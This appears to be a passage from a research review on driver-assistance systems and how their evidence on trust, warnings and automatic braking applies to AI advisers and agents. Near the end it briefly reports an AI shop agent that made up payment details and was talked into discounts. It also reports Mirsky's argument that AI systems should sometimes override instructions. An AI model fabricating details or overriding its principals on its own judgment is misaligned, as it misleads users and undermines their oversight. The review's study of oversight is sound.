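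Drivers who held this belief braked as often as other drivers but started braking later. The researchers asked only the novices about trust, and among them the delay appeared only when trust in automatic braking was higher.

This result is hard to reconcile with Inagaki's argument, because some participants relied a little on the other car's brakes even though they could not control or correct them. They had something to gain, since a driver who waits before braking may not have to slow down at all. But they still protected themselves in the end, so the experiment shows that they delayed braking rather than left their safety to the other car.

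In real traffic, drivers usually can't tell which systems an approaching car has. But as automatic braking becomes universal, they could come to assume that every car will brake for them. Pedestrians and cyclists might make the same assumption, though this experiment did not include them.

### Whether warnings make drivers less careful

A warning system gives drivers less reason to relax than one that brakes or steers, since they still have to act themselves. But they can still rely on it to detect danger. Some drivers in the experiments by Abe and colleagues and by Lees and Lee seem to have done this, because they responded later when they had learned to expect an alarm.

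Rudin-Brown and Noy (2002), in *Investigation of Behavioral Adaptation to Lane Departure Warnings*, had drivers enter numbers on a device while driving in a simulator and on a test track. With reliable warnings, drivers kept to their lane better in both settings, which suggests that the warnings did not make them careless about steering.

More worryingly, the drivers tended to report high trust in the system even when the researchers had deliberately made it inaccurate. Whatever the system's accuracy, trust was more likely to grow among people who believe that outside forces control what happens to them, and among those who don't seek out thrills. In Lees and Lee's experiment, however, false alarms clearly lowered trust. Rudin-Brown and Noy's drivers may have been too busy with the numbers to notice all the errors, and drivers most need accurate warnings when they are busy.

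Small differences in design can decide whether a warning makes drivers more or less careful. In a 1997 simulator experiment that Issues in Science and Technology describes, Wiel Janssen and Hugh Thomas compared three ways of helping drivers avoid a rear-end collision:

- The accelerator pedal became harder to press when the time to collision fell below 4 seconds.
- The pedal did the same, but also whenever the time headway fell below 1 second.
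- A red line on the windshield showed how far the car would travel before it could stop.

Only the simplest pedal made driving safer, because drivers using it spent less time within a second of the car ahead and did not speed up. A driver closing in at 20 km/h would feel this pedal's signal about 22 metres from the car ahead, which is about one second's headway at 80 km/h. The pedal could therefore prompt drivers to slow down before they got too close.

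Adding the headway rule should have made the pedal safer still, but drivers then went faster and spent more time less than a second behind the car ahead. They can't simply have settled just outside the limit, because they were inside it more often. *Issues in Science and Technology* suggests that two separate triggers made the system harder to understand. The red line also led to more close following in fog, perhaps because drivers treated the distance it showed as all they needed. (A braking distance does not include the distance a car travels before its driver reacts.)

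Advice about when to go can have a similar effect. *Evaluation of assistance systems allowing older drivers to intercept moving inter-vehicular space* tested displays that helped drivers cross through a gap between moving vehicles. With a display below the line of sight, drivers, especially older ones, left a slightly smaller safety margin in some conditions than they did without help. The researchers note that this is compatible with Wilde's theory. But drivers may instead have aimed for whatever the display marked as acceptable, without wanting more risk than before.

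In the on-road trial with 108 drivers described earlier, lane departures fell by almost half once the warnings were on. Following distance is harder to interpret. In an earlier NHTSA trial, cars had both a forward collision warning and adaptive cruise control, which kept a headway that the driver set between 1 and 2 seconds. The average headway in such a car depends partly on that setting and on how often the driver uses cruise control. To isolate the warning's effect, researchers have to compare only periods when the driver controlled the speed.

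### Systems that drivers use all the time

Drivers see continuous assistance work on every trip, and they benefit from relying on it. On Inagaki's account, overreliance should be most common with this kind of system.

The early studies of adaptive cruise control that Steunpunt Verkeersveiligheid reviews had conflicting results for speed and headway. In a 1998 simulator study, Marika Hoedemaeker and Karel Brookhuis found that drivers went faster with the system, came closer to the car ahead and braked harder in an emergency. Whether they normally drove fast or slowly made little difference. In a 1995 trial on a major highway in moderate traffic, Nicholas Ward and colleagues also found higher speeds and shorter headways, and drivers more often failed to yield to other traffic. But in 1997 Neville Stanton and colleagues found no difference in speed or headway, and one on-road test found that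 the system provided a substantial safety margin over driving without it.

Part of the disagreement may come from the equipment. Adaptive cruise control keeps the headway that the driver selects from the settings its designers offer, so a short headway may reflect the available settings rather than a willingness to take risks. Drivers' attention is a better test of whether they take more risk, and the findings on attention are more consistent.

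In 2004, Christina Rudin-Brown and Heather Parker had 18 drivers follow a car around a 6.9 km test track and press the brake when its brake lights came on. With adaptive cruise control, drivers responded more slowly, and they responded within a safe time about 33% less often. The effect was strongest in people who seek thrills. Drivers also kept to their lane less accurately, although the system controlled only their speed.

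Late reactions caused crashes in the simulators. In a 1995 study by Lena Nilsson, drivers approached a stationary queue that the cruise control could not detect. Drivers using cruise control reacted too late and hit the queue more often than those driving without it, even though they had been told about its limits. In Stanton and colleagues' experiment, four of the 12 drivers hit the car ahead when the system failed.

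This can happen to a driver who is looking at the road. In the earlier example, a driver at 25 metres a second needed about 3.06 seconds to react and stop before a stationary vehicle. Suppose the driver expects cruise control to start slowing the car 5 seconds before impact. If it doesn't, and the driver waits 2 seconds to see whether it will, only 3 seconds remain, which is slightly too few. Drivers can usually override cruise control in time, as Inagaki thought, if they see at once that it has failed, but trust makes them slower to see it.

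Early systems failed to detect queues partly by design. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, they ignored stationary objects so that they would not brake for things beside the road on a curve. This left drivers to deal with a rare hazard that most of their experience had taught them the car would handle. Many newer systems do brake for stopped traffic, which prevents many of these failures but gives drivers more reason to expect help in the cases that remain.

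In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 drivers supervise a car that drove itself reliably for 30 minutes and then failed to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one of them (28%) were looking at the obstacle when they hit it.

These drivers saw the obstacle and apparently expected the car to deal with it. This matches two of Inagaki's forms of overtrust: assuming that a system that has always coped will cope again, and assuming that it has a good reason for what it is doing. The drivers had not used the system's help to nap or read messages, so a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road would have detected no problem. Half an hour without an error is a demanding test because nothing reminds drivers that errors happen, but such periods will become more common as the systems improve.

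### Speeding tickets and expert opinion

Official records can show whether people with safety systems break more rules, though not why. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* combined one year of national data from Israel on three safety systems and on speeding tickets. Overall, the systems were associated with more speeding tickets. When the researchers accounted for parking tickets, as a sign of a general tendency to break rules, the association remained only where there were also parking tickets.

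The researchers interpret this as adaptation among people who are already prone to violations. That is possible, but people who drive more could also get more tickets of both kinds and be more likely to have newer cars with these systems. Data from a single year cannot show whether anyone began to speed after getting a system.

Experts often sound more certain about misuse than the measurements justify. Claims Journal's *Misuse of Driver-Assistance Systems Biggest Risk to Road Safety, Survey Finds* (2026) reports a survey of over 1,000 transport specialists in ten countries. Thirty percent named misunderstanding or misuse of driving assistance as the leading cause of safety problems, and two-thirds thought advertising overstated what the systems can do. The Italian brake maker Brembo paid for the survey.

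The specialists may well be right about the advertising, which could create overtrust in drivers who have never seen a system work, but they gave opinions and did not measure driving. They also grouped emergency braking and continuous assistance together as "driving assistance", although the evidence that drivers stop paying attention comes almost entirely from continuous assistance.

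## What crash records show

Crash records reflect everything drivers do with these systems, including ignoring warnings, switching systems off and following more closely. Cars that can brake by themselves have far fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars that only warn. Lane systems that warn and those that steer both have small effects on crashes where a car leaves the road, and it is less certain that steering works better than warning.

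### How researchers compare crash rates

The largest analyses come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its 2025 report, *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance*, matched equipment records for 98 million American vehicles with police reports from 16 states.

Police reports show which cars crashed, but not how far the others were driven. Researchers therefore compare crashes that a system should prevent with crashes that it should not affect. To study automatic emergency braking, PARTS counted cars that hit the vehicle ahead and cars that were hit from behind. Whether a car is hit from behind depends mostly on the other driver, so the second count is a rough measure of how much a group of cars is driven in traffic.

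| PARTS, 2015–2023 models | Hit the vehicle ahead | Hit from behind | First number divided by second |
|---|---|---|---|
| With automatic braking | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without it | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing 0.316 by 0.756 gives 0.42, a reduction of 58%. Some of that reduction comes from other differences between the two groups of cars and their drivers. It fell to 49% after PARTS adjusted for many of these, including the driver's age and gender, the weather, the speed limit, and the vehicle's type and model year.

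The adjustment matters much more for lane systems. For cars with lane departure prevention but no lane centering, the same division gives a 32% reduction in crashes where a single vehicle leaves the road, but the adjusted reduction is only 5%. An error in the adjustment that hardly changed the braking result could therefore erase the lane-system result or double it. In an earlier PARTS analysis, *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, Aukema, Berman and colleagues also report evidence that the road-departure results are more sensitive to how the statistical model is set up.

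Mileage data support the usual method of estimating how much automatic braking reduces crashes. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings from two models per carmaker. Automatic braking reduced front-to-rear crashes per mile driven by 50%, compared with the 48% reduction PARTS estimated for the same cars using that method.

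Other vehicles also rear-ended the cars with automatic braking 6% less often per mile. If the braking system caused this, the usual method slightly understates its benefit, and the 49% should be about 52%. But the mileage data did not include drivers' age or sex, so the difference may instead come from more careful drivers.

### What can bias the comparison

Drivers who pay extra for a safety package may be more cautious than those who don't, which would make the package look more effective than it is. Researchers can adjust for age and gender, but police reports do not record how cautious a driver usually is.

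This bias should shrink once a system becomes standard, because cautious and careless buyers then both get it. But that leaves researchers few cars of the same age without the system. Newer cars tend to crash less anyway, so comparing them with older ones exaggerates the system's benefit. For models from 2020 onward, PARTS subtracted an estimate of this advantage, assuming that the trend from 2015 to 2019 had continued.

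Carmakers also tend to sell several systems together. Scharber (2024), in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, warns that part of an apparent benefit of lane keeping may come from automatic braking or blind spot warning in the same car. Aukema and colleagues adjusted for blind spot warning in their analysis of lane systems but not for other systems.

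None of these analyses could establish whether a system was on at the time of the crash. They compare cars with and without a system, so their results describe the system as drivers actually use it.

Police reports also miss many minor crashes. If automatic braking turns a serious crash into a bump that nobody reports, the crash appears in the data as prevented, when in fact the braking made it much less severe.

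### Warning and braking in front-to-rear crashes

The 49% reduction is for cars that both warn and brake, because every car with automatic braking in the study also had a forward collision warning. In 2025, PARTS did not estimate the effect of the warning alone because too few newer cars had only a warning. The best comparison therefore comes from the earlier analysis by Aukema and colleagues, which covered 93 models from 2015 to 2020 and crashes in 13 states. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which account for chance but not for the biases above.

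| Aukema and colleagues, reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Warning only | Warning and automatic braking |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 16% (13 to 20%) | 49% (48 to 50%) |
| Crashes with any injury | 19% (13 to 25%) | 53% (51 to 54%) |
| Crashes with a serious or fatal injury | 21% (−7 to 41%) | 42% (33 to 50%) |

Out of 100 crashes that would happen with neither a warning nor automatic braking, about 84 would still happen with a warning alone and 51 with both. Adding the braking prevents about 39% of the crashes that would happen with the warning alone. This difference is too large to be due to chance, and bias would have to be very strong to explain all of it.

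These results can also be used to estimate how often drivers respond to a warning in time. In Inagaki and Sheridan's equations, warnings and automatic braking differ only by the probability *r* that the driver responds in time. Dividing 16% by 49% gives an *r* of about 0.33, far below the 0.8 assumed in the earlier example. The estimate is rough because cars that only warn may have had worse sensors, and because automatic braking doesn't prevent every crash it detects. A low *r* also doesn't prove distrust, since many drivers may have believed the warning but had too little time to respond.

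Cox and colleagues cite several older studies, including Jessica Cicchino's from 2017 and one by Leslie and colleagues from 2021, that consistently found crash reductions of up to half for cars that both warn the driver and brake by themselves.

The systems have also improved. PARTS found a 46% reduction for models from 2015 to 2017 and a 52% reduction for models from 2021 to 2023.

### Why trucks may be different

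In trucks, a warning may work almost as well as automatic braking. In a study by Teoh, cited in *An investigation of truck drivers' behaviour* (Schindler, Bianchi Piccinini and Decoster, 2025), forward collision warning and emergency braking each reduced rear-end crashes by just over 40%.

Professional drivers may respond to warnings more reliably than other drivers, or the automatic brakes on these trucks may have added little. Schindler and colleagues analyzed emergency braking events from Volvo and Renault trucks in France and Germany. In about three quarters of them, the driver was already braking when the collision warning sounded, which suggests that truck drivers often notice the danger without help.

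Schindler and colleagues then examined 117 highway events in which the driver had not yet braked. In 59% of these, the driver reacted within half a second of the warning, which they consider too soon to be a response to it. Simply counting drivers who brake after a warning would therefore greatly overstate how many respond to it. The sample included only events in which the truck also began to brake by itself, so it left out cases where a warning alone was enough.

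### Where automatic braking helps less

PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that automatic braking led to 57% fewer crashes in which the worst injury was minor and 42% fewer with a serious or fatal injury. Automatic braking should reduce serious injuries more than it reduces crashes, because it also makes some of the remaining crashes less severe, but the study found this larger reduction only for lesser injuries.

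One likely reason is the kind of vehicle ahead. PARTS found that automatic braking was less effective when the other vehicle was a motorcycle, a bus or a large truck. Kidd and colleagues found a similar weakness in how forward collision warnings respond to motorcycles and trucks, which are common in fatal rear-end crashes. If the car fails to detect a vehicle in time, neither a warning nor an intervention can help much.

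Cars that can brake for pedestrians hit pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles 9% less often (3 to 14%). So a system that brakes or steers by itself can have a small effect even though it does not depend on the driver's response.

Older drivers also benefit less, although one might expect a car that makes up for slow reactions to help them most. Aukema and colleagues found a reduction of 34% for drivers aged 75 and over, compared with 49% for all drivers. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that older drivers may use the system less, drive differently or have different kinds of crashes.

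The newest analysis, PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), again found that cars with automatic braking made up an unexpectedly large share of front-to-rear crashes involving older drivers, curved roads and wintry surfaces. This suggests where carmakers should look for weaknesses, but the analysis does not estimate how many crashes the system prevented in these conditions.

### Warning and prevention in lane departures

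For lane systems, PARTS studied crashes in which a single vehicle left the road. It excluded sideswipes because police reports often do not show which of the two cars left its lane.

| Reduction in single-vehicle road departures | Warning only | Warning and prevention | Warning, prevention and lane centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aukema and colleagues, 2015–2020 models | 3% (−2 to 8%) | 8% (5 to 12%) | 9% (4 to 14%) |
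| PARTS, 2015–2023 models | 2% (−1 to 5%) | 5% (3 to 8%) | 4% (1 to 8%) |

In both analyses, the warning alone had no statistically significant effect, while the systems that also steer did. This is weaker evidence for steering than it may seem, because the confidence intervals for the two kinds of system overlap and the true difference could be very small. The two analyses also share much of their data, so they aren't independent confirmation.

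Steering systems have a somewhat greater advantage over warnings when only injury crashes are counted. For crashes with a moderate or worse injury, PARTS found a reduction of 9.2% with prevention and 10.6% with prevention plus lane centering, but no significant reduction with a warning alone.

Older studies found a similar pattern. Cox and colleagues report crash reductions of 3 to 11% for lane departure warning and slightly larger reductions for lane departure prevention. Their sources include a 2018 study by Cicchino for warning and, for prevention, Dean and Riexinger's *Estimating the Real-World Benefits of Lane Departure Warning and Lane Keeping Assist* (2022) and a 2023 study by the same researchers. Scharber left the 2022 study out of a comparison of results because studies of its kind had small samples or did not adjust for other differences between cars.

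Scharber's own estimate for lane departure prevention is much higher than the others. Models with the system were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road-departure crash, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 42%. The estimate excludes crashes that began with a loss of control, such as a skid, which lane systems are not designed to prevent.

Loss of control explains only a little of the weak effect in the PARTS data. Ali, Terranova and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Lane Keeping and Departure Scenarios Using Large-Scale Naturalistic Driving Data*, found that loss of control preceded 22% of road-departure crashes. If lane systems can't prevent any of those, a 5% reduction overall means a reduction of about 6.4% in the rest. The effect may also be weak because many drivers who drift off the road are asleep or otherwise incapacitated, and many others may have switched the system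 off.

### How non-use hides part of the effect

Suppose a system reduces the relevant crashes by a fraction *e* when it is on, and a share *u* of drivers leave it on. Those who switch it off get no benefit, so the reduction across all equipped cars is:

observed reduction = *u* × *e*

If researchers observe an 11% reduction and only half the drivers have the system on, the reduction when it is on is 0.11 / 0.5, or 22%.

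This assumes that drivers who switch the system off would otherwise crash as often as those who leave it on, which may not be true. Careless drivers who often drift get the most alerts, so they have the most reason to switch the system off. If the half of drivers who switch it off would have had two thirds of the crashes, the system could act on only the remaining third, and an observed 11% reduction in crashes would imply a 33% reduction when the system is on. If that half were careful drivers who would have had only a third of the crashes, the same 11% would imply 16.5%.

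Dealership observers found activation rates for lane systems of 51% in 2016 and 87% in 2023. At those rates, the 5% reduction for lane departure prevention implies a reduction of between 6 and 10% when the system is on. That is still far below the 49% for automatic braking, so non-use can't explain most of the gap.

How often drivers leave the systems on also does not easily explain why prevention appears to work better than a warning alone. If warnings were on 35% more often, to match the higher use of prevention in 2016, their 2% reduction would rise to only 2.7%, compared with 5% for prevention. However, the results are so uncertain that the remaining difference could be chance.

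The correction for automatic braking is small, because adjusting even for the 93% activation rate in cars where drivers could turn it off would raise the figure only from 49% to 53%.

The observed reduction is the better guide to how many crashes a system prevents in practice, so a regulator choosing between a warning that drivers turn off and an intervention that they keep on should compare observed reductions. The corrected figure shows what a system could do if everyone left it on. An engineer trying to improve the warning needs to know whether the problem is low use (*u*) or low effectiveness when the system is on (*e*). If *e* stayed the same, the rise in use from 51% to 87% would increase a lane system's benefit by about 70%. PARTS found no significant improvement between older and newer models, but the effect is so small that even a 70% increase would be hard to detect.

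### What the records can show about risk compensation

If owners of cars with automatic brakes follow more closely, as drivers did in the simulator, the 49% figure already includes any extra front-to-rear crashes that result. Risk compensation therefore does not cancel the benefit of automatic braking in these crashes, although Wilde's theory would predict that it does.

Crash records cannot show how much of the expected reduction in crashes is lost because people drive differently. If automatic braking would have prevented 60% of crashes with unchanged driving, an actual reduction of 49% means that Evans's *f* is −0.18, so changes in driving cancelled about a fifth of the expected reduction. If it would have prevented only 49%, they cancelled none of it. Estimating *f* would require a separate, reliable estimate of the expected reduction, because crash records provide only the actual one.

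Drivers' extra risk-taking could also lead to other kinds of crashes. Someone who trusts the car to brake may look at a phone more often and drift off the road, and a comparison of front-to-rear crashes would not count that crash.

If automatic braking often led other drivers to hit the car from behind, by braking when it didn't need to or stopping too abruptly, these crashes should be more common in equipped cars. In the mileage data, PARTS found them slightly less common. This is good evidence against a large problem across the cars studied, though it doesn't rule out harm from particular models with serious faults.

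For lane departure warning, the observed reduction in crashes may be zero, so the records do not rule out risk compensation, in which drivers cancel the benefit by driving less carefully. But the warning could also have almost no effect because many drivers switch it off and some are unable to respond to it.

The results for lane centering are harder to interpret. It steers continuously when it is on, yet cars with it did no better than cars with lane departure prevention alone. PARTS found the smallest benefit on roads with speed limits of 65 mph or more. Drivers probably use lane centering most on these roads, and they may pay less attention because the car is steering. They may also have had it off when they crashed. Only data from the cars could show which explanation is right.

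## How far the driving evidence applies to AI systems that advise or act

A collision warning resembles an AI system that recommends something and leaves the decision to a person. Emergency braking resembles one that steps in to block or correct an action. Continuous driving assistance resembles an AI agent that carries out a task, such as answering emails or editing files, while a person supervises. Researchers have made parts of this comparison, but the full set of three pairings is an inference from how the systems work.

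Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars, and a medical AI that suggests diagnoses with one that gives treatment through connected devices. The first system in each pair advises, as a warning does, while the second acts, as emergency braking does. But the second system carries out a whole task, whereas emergency braking interrupts a person who is driving.

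### Why most agents resemble continuous assistance

Emergency braking interrupts the driver only briefly, whereas the user of an AI agent deliberately hands over a task, and the agent may then work for minutes or hours. The user can do something else during that time, and Inagaki expected overreliance on adaptive cruise control because it offers drivers the same benefit.

The best driving evidence is for automatic emergency braking. Cars with it had about half as many front-to-rear crashes as cars without it, while cars with lane centering did no better than cars with lane departure prevention alone. Citing automatic braking as a reason to trust AI agents therefore applies evidence about a brief intervention to systems that act continuously.

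Some AI systems resemble emergency braking. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) describes a guardrail, software that predicts whether the actions an AI agent is about to take will lead to harm and replaces unsafe ones with safe ones. The researchers tested it in simulated driving, online shopping and driver assistance. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) compares a similar "shield" directly with automatic emergency braking in an automated car. In one example, the shield avoided a collision by braking earlier and more gently.

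A guardrail that corrects an AI agent does not overrule a human at that moment, so the evidence on how drivers react to a car that resists their steering does not directly apply. The evidence on drivers switching systems off may still apply, because the person who runs the agent could disable a guardrail that keeps interrupting useful work.

### Advice can already be a choice

Warnings are an imperfect match for AI advice, because advice can also include choosing an action. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divide what a machine can take over into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A collision warning covers the first two, and emergency braking covers all four. An AI system that recommends a particular trade covers the first three, even if a person places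 the order.

Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis of how the degree of automation affects performance and people's awareness of the situation. They used a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the outcome tends to improve with more automation. Performance tended to improve with more automation while the automation worked (average correlation 0.51, 16 experiments), but it tended to get worse with more automation when the automation broke down and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34, 9 experiments). People also tended to be less aware of the situation with more automation (−0.29, 11 experiments).

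The trade-off was largest in six experiments that compared automation that only analyzes information with automation that also helps choose an action. The averages were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 after it failed. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing an action keeps people aware of what is going on. But only two of the six experiments seem to have measured performance after a failure, so the −0.90 is much less certain than it looks.

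If they are right about where the boundary lies, an AI system that recommends an action has more in common with automation that acts than with a collision warning. A doctor who reads that a scan shows a shadow still has to decide what to do, while a doctor who reads a recommended prescription only has to agree. The findings on warnings should therefore apply best to AI systems that point out a problem. (The contrast is less sharp in a car, where a driver who learns of a danger ahead has little to choose between besides braking and steering.)

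Leaving the last step to a person may still help. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when the computer identified a target and they released the weapon than they did under full automation.

Doing nothing also has a different effect with some AI advice. A warning does not brake the car if the driver does nothing, but an error in AI-written code stays there unless the programmer fixes it. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) counts leaving an AI system's output unrevised as delegation. By that definition, whether a system advises or acts depends partly on the user.

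Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, and the tasks were mostly simple. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones. An AI agent working in a large company probably resembles those complex systems more than a laboratory task does, so the direction of these results is more useful than their size.

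### Time to respond

A driver may have only two or three seconds after a collision warning, and crash records suggest very roughly that a third of drivers respond in time. Someone who reads an AI system's recommended trade or diagnosis usually has minutes or hours. Automatic braking has a large advantage over warnings partly because drivers have so little time, so that advantage should not be used to estimate how much an AI system would gain by acting instead of advising.

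The effect of false alarms should carry over better, since it depends on what people have learned from earlier alarms. A bank employee who gets a hundred mistaken fraud alerts for every real one has much the same reason to doubt the next alert as a driver whose car beeps at roadside signs. But the employee has time to check the alert, so the doubt may do less harm.

More time also makes a third option practical, which is to ask a person before acting. An agent can usually wait for approval before it makes a payment, but a car cannot pause in front of an obstacle to ask the driver whether to brake. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, describe agents that work alone until they are stuck or need a person's approval for an important action, but warn that users may stop paying attention and approve requests without thinking.

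The base-rate problem of collision warnings also applies to AI agents that ask for approval. If an agent asks 50 times a working day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user would see a harmful request about once every 20 working days, after approving roughly 1,000 harmless ones. Asking only about actions that could do serious damage would make each request more worth reading.

Some AI agents give people no more time to intervene than a car does. If an agent acts every two seconds and its supervisor checks every ten minutes, it takes 300 actions between checks. A guardrail that acts by itself is easier to justify in such cases, as emergency braking is, because a person may not react in time.

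### How often people see the system work

People who use an AI agent every day see it succeed many times, as drivers do with adaptive cruise control. The evidence that drivers respond late when continuous assistance fails should therefore apply to these users too, at least in the direction of the effect. A user who reads an agent's plan, sees something odd and assumes there is a good reason for it would be like a driver who sees an obstacle and expects the car to deal with it.

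Inagaki's argument that drivers will not rely too much on emergency braking does not apply to AI agents that act often, because it assumes that people rarely see the system act. It applies much better to an AI guardrail that steps in once a year. But like drivers with emergency braking, users of that guardrail would have little chance to learn what it fails to catch.

### Whether an action can be undone

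A driver cannot undo a crash or a burst of false braking. An AI agent's actions vary much more in how reversible they are. A user can restore an earlier version of a file, but cannot recall an email that someone has read. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that reversibility is a property of the action and does not depend on who approves it.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the SAE levels to company software, with a special role for the ability to undo changes. An automated car that can't continue should reach a safe condition, such as being stopped at the roadside. In the model, the equivalent is to return the software to its last stable state. This works only for changes inside the company's own systems, since restoring a database does not recover a payment that has already been sent.

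A car should require more certainty of danger to brake than to warn. A similar rule can apply to AI systems that act or advise, but the size of the difference cannot be carried over from driving. If a mistaken action is very easy to reverse, an AI system needs little more certainty to act than to advise.

An experiment with one agent suggests that users care about this too. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. Each student gave it five tasks. In one, the agent compared three internship offers and recommended the best. In another, it wrote an email to a professor and sent it from a test account. In a third, it worked out which version of an assignment to submit but left the student to submit it.

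| Pochampally and colleagues, average ratings from 1 to 5 | Recommend an internship | Check an assignment | Write and send an email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 4.70 | 4.80 | 3.70 |
| Trust | 3.95 | 3.80 | 3.10 |
| Wish for the agent to ask before acting | 2.50 | 2.40 | 4.65 |

Students trusted the agent significantly less when it sent the email, and they felt much more strongly that it should ask first. All 20 said the lack of confirmation was a risk. One had told the agent to send the email but still thought it should have waited for a review.

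Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust falls more when an action is visible to others and irreversible than when the stakes are high. They acknowledge that the tasks differed in several ways. The students also rated the email a full point lower for success, which could explain some of the lost trust. The researchers class the assignment check as irreversible, although the agent took no irreversible step in it. The comparison is therefore better evidence that trust differs between advising and acting than of why it differs.

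Drivers in the simulator accepted automatic braking about as readily as a warning, but the email result is a reason not to expect people to accept an AI agent's actions as readily as its advice. A driver in an emergency has no time to answer a question, whereas a student can easily read an email before it goes out.

The experiment lasted about 45 minutes per person, so it can't show whether the students would still want to be asked after a month of requests. Drivers' stated views often didn't match the settings they used, and *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that people's reported trust in AI can also differ from how much they actually rely on it.

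### How narrow the task is

An AI agent with a broad job can fail in many more ways than emergency braking, which has only one job. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) describes how an AI agent that ran a small shop for a month made up payment details, priced goods below cost and let customers talk it into discounts. A regulator can learn a good deal about a brake from a few prescribed collisions on a test track, but a test of the agent's pricing would have missed the invented payment details.

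Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, argues that AI systems should sometimes refuse or override instructions, as a guide dog refuses to lead its owner into traffic. Mirsky finds that existing machines that take over from people are mainly used in navigation, and attributes this to navigation's clear goals, well-defined rules and reliable sensor data. Surgery, education and mental health lack these advantages. The investigations of false braking show that sensor data are not always reliable even in navigation.

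The crash reductions from automatic braking should not be assumed to apply to general-purpose agents. They are more relevant to a narrow guardrail, such as one that blocks payments to unknown accounts. Muslim and Itoh found that automatic steering lost its advantage when it could not detect the hazard, and this should apply to both kinds of system. Users will probably find it harder to work out what a general-purpose agent cannot handle than drivers do with automatic braking.

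### Whether the user could do the task and spot a mistake

Every licensed driver can steer and brake without help, so if continuous assistance fails, the main question is whether the driver notices in time. But many people use AI for things they cannot do themselves, such as writing software in a language they can't read. They may watch an agent carefully and still be unable to take over if it fails.

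The finding that supervisors respond late should also apply to users who don't understand the material an AI system is working on, and their difficulties may well be greater. Keeping the driver's eyes on the road is a remedy that applies less well to them, because paying attention doesn't give them the knowledge they lack. Feng and colleagues add that such users can make an agent's result worse by intervening. A second expert or an automatic check may be more useful than asking them to supervise.

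Drivers can also recognize many of the system's mistakes because they can see when the car beeps at an empty road. Mistakes in a legal summary or a data analysis may look exactly like correct work. Pochampally and colleagues cite a study by Virk and Liu in which people who did not program often missed critical flaws in AI-generated analyses, even after being warned that the AI makes mistakes.

False alarms lowered drivers' trust when drivers recognized them. Obvious AI errors should lower users' trust too, and *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* reports earlier research in which a few visible errors reduced trust by more than the evidence warranted. But errors that nobody notices cannot reduce trust. They more closely resemble the errors in Rudin-Brown and Noy's experiment, in which busy drivers reported high trust in a lane warning that the researchers had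 made inaccurate.

Hidden errors also make it harder to learn from large numbers of cases. Police record many serious crashes, but a wrong figure in a report may never be traced to the AI system that produced it, so researchers could not simply repeat the crash studies for AI advice.

### Driving levels for AI agents

Several recent papers borrow the SAE levels of driving automation for AI agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt them into six levels of autonomy, from a system that acts only as its user dictates to one that needs no oversight. Mirsky also extends the SAE levels to AI.

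Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Agents*, borrow the SAE scale for AI systems that manage and analyze data. They say "data agent" is used as loosely as "self-driving" once was, when it covered everything from driver assistance to cars that need no driver. In their view, the SAE levels gave engineers, regulators and the public a common language and made clear who was responsible. They hope a similar scale will keep users from rejecting good results or relying on bad ones. *Data Agents* (2026) also uses a similar six-level scale.

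It is reasonable to hope that levels of automation will make responsibility clearer, but the SAE levels have not cleared up the public's confusion. Surveys have found consumers unsure whether they can already buy a self-driving car. It is easier to argue that the levels have succeeded with regulators, since *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) cites them as an example of a scale that can serve as a basis for regulation and industry practice. For its own risk classes, however, the framework uses the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are based on the user's role and do not come from driving.

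The scales use the same numbers for different arrangements:

| Scale | The person's role at Level 2 | The person's role at Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, for cars | Supervises while the car steers and controls its speed | None, under specified conditions |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Stays ready to take control | Oversees the system outside specified circumstances |
| Mirsky | Handles what falls outside defined subtasks | Can override the system |
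| Zhu and colleagues | Manages the overall process | Looks on |
| *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* | Decides whether to follow each recommendation | Leaves even critical actions to the system within a set domain |
| Feng and colleagues | Plans and works alongside the agent | Approves important actions |

In the company-software model, a Level 2 system only gives advice, while a Level 2 car on the SAE scale steers. A regulator who applied evidence about Level 2 cars to Level 2 software would be comparing a system that intervenes with one that advises.

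An agent's level also indicates little about how much damage it can do. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents it studied at Mirsky's Level 2 because they could not reliably recognize when to hand a task back to a person. Yet they could send emails, run commands and manage files. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel address this by rating an agent separately on its power to affect the world, the complexity of its goals and the range of its tasks.

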